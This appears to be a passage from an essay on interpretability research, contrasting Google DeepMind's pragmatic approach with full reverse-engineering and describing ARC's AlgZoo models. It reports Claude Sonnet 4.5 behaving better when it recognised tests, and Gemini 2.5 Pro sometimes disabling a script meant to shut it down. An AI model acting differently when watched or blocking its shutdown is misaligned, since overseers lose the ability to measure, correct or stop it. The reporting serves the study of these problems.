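Unification could also be achievable but not worth the effort. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now choose a problem that matters for making AGI safe, find a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

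Their leading example comes from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly dropped to 0% on the company's tests, because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness and found misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite all the research that had gone into them.

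Nanda's team had a similar experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress largely by how well they reconstructed activations. It also predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

In another project, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

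None of these results required an explanation that also covered other behaviours. The team is also wary that findings from toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small may not generalise to the most capable models. Much of the evidence about shared circuits comes from small models.

But the steering result does seem to depend on some unity, since a vector from one pair of prompts could hardly have changed behaviour across a set of tests unless the model represented being tested in a similar way in many of them. Google DeepMind also accepts testing a prediction from a hypothesis about the model as a proxy task, as long as the hypothesis bears on the larger problem. A prediction that an intervention will transfer between two tasks could qualify. The team wants complete reverse-engineering to continue as one approach among several.

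### Why understand more than the task requires?

Gao replies that researchers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares such fixes to changing vaguely relevant settings in a broken program until it runs again.

The Sonnet experiment has a weakness of this kind. Subtracting the vector might have made the model behave badly for a reason other than hiding the test from it. For example, the vector might also have contained concepts related to misalignment. Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely but calls it an important confounder to check for. Knowing which parts of the model use the vector, and for what, would help rule it out.

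In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, Richard Ngo objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their work would change the world, especially before they had done it. The team accepts that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but argues that researchers already favour it too much because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that the pragmatic standard drives out the standard of understanding. If interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that do, whether or not they produce understanding.

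There are doubts about Gao's goal too. One reader of his post replied that models inherit more of the world's detail than any human can hold in mind. Another, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data but no single explanation for all of it. The circuit for completing names shows how this could begin, since its supposed algorithm fits the original prompts but not prompts in which both names appear twice. A complete set of local explanations would cover all the data without unification, so Gao could get much of what he wants while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not.

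*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which we train an AI assistant to understand the model for us. In one version, the assistant learns to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, but must pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The post argues that efficient explanations must exploit the way networks combine parts, and that pragmatic researchers underrate this. But if the assistant succeeded, the unified account might exist only inside the assistant, and people would get answers one at a time.

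### A network with 432 parameters

In January 2026, the research organisation ARC responded to the debate by releasing *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny models for others to explain. ARC judges an explanation by whether researchers can use it to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on sample inputs. It also counts how many bits of surprise they have to accept in making the estimate.

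ARC's smallest example is a ten-parameter model that identifies the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation involves checking the signs and sizes of weights (14 bits), comparing pairs of coefficients (4 bits) and confirming that two other pairs are almost equal (22 bits). ARC considers this 40-bit explanation a full understanding, because selecting the weights during training plausibly took about as many bits.

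By this standard, finding common structure is useful. The next model has 32 parameters, and ARC didn't think checking every case separately was enough. It used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and believes it more or less understands the model.

ARC has not managed this with a model of 432 parameters. The model reads ten numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, with 95.3% accuracy. Five of its 16 neurons are variations on one idea, keeping track of the largest number so far, sometimes with one number left out. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, so comparing these maxima helps to find the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design a 22-neuron network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are more densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons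 to its own.

The Google DeepMind team similarly thinks that networks in general contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. A single idea explained about a third of the neurons in ARC's model. We can't tell yet whether the rest are a collection of heuristics or follow a second idea that nobody has found. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this model's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

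### Predictions about trained networks

No one has published an agreed list of predictions for the two sides, but their positions suggest different results for several measurements:

| Measurement | If networks mostly reuse general parts | If they have a few clear parts and many local heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct parts researchers need as they explain more behaviours | Levels off | Keeps growing almost in proportion |
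| Accuracy with only the most widely shared parts | Close to the full model's | Well below it, and each further part adds a little |
| Using an account of one task to predict interventions on a new task | Works better than guessing from how similar the tasks look | Works no better, except for the few clear parts |
| Effort needed to explain the next model | Falls as researchers recognise familiar parts | Stays about the same for models of the same size |

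The first measurement is fairly easy to make precise. Suppose again that each behaviour uses five parts, but that these are chosen at random from the same 40. After studying ten behaviours, researchers should have found about 29 distinct parts, compared with 50 if nothing were shared. After twenty, they should have found about 37, compared with 100. They would have to choose the behaviours without looking for similar ones. They would also have to keep the method of decomposition fixed, because feature splitting could make the count grow even if the network reused its parts.

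These measurements wouldn't settle the whole dispute. Google DeepMind says that its change of direction did not depend on its picture of networks. The team wants research to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. Even if networks are full of reusable parts, finding them would be of limited help on that schedule if it took twenty years.

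A more direct test would have one group build a steering vector for test awareness while another works out the mechanism behind it. Both groups would then adapt their interventions to newly written tests and a new model, and an independent team would record how well each intervention worked and how much effort it took to adapt. If understanding carries over as Gao expects, the second group should gain an advantage with each change. If the first group can make an equally good vector from a new pair of prompts each time, the extra understanding would not have been worth the effort on this problem.
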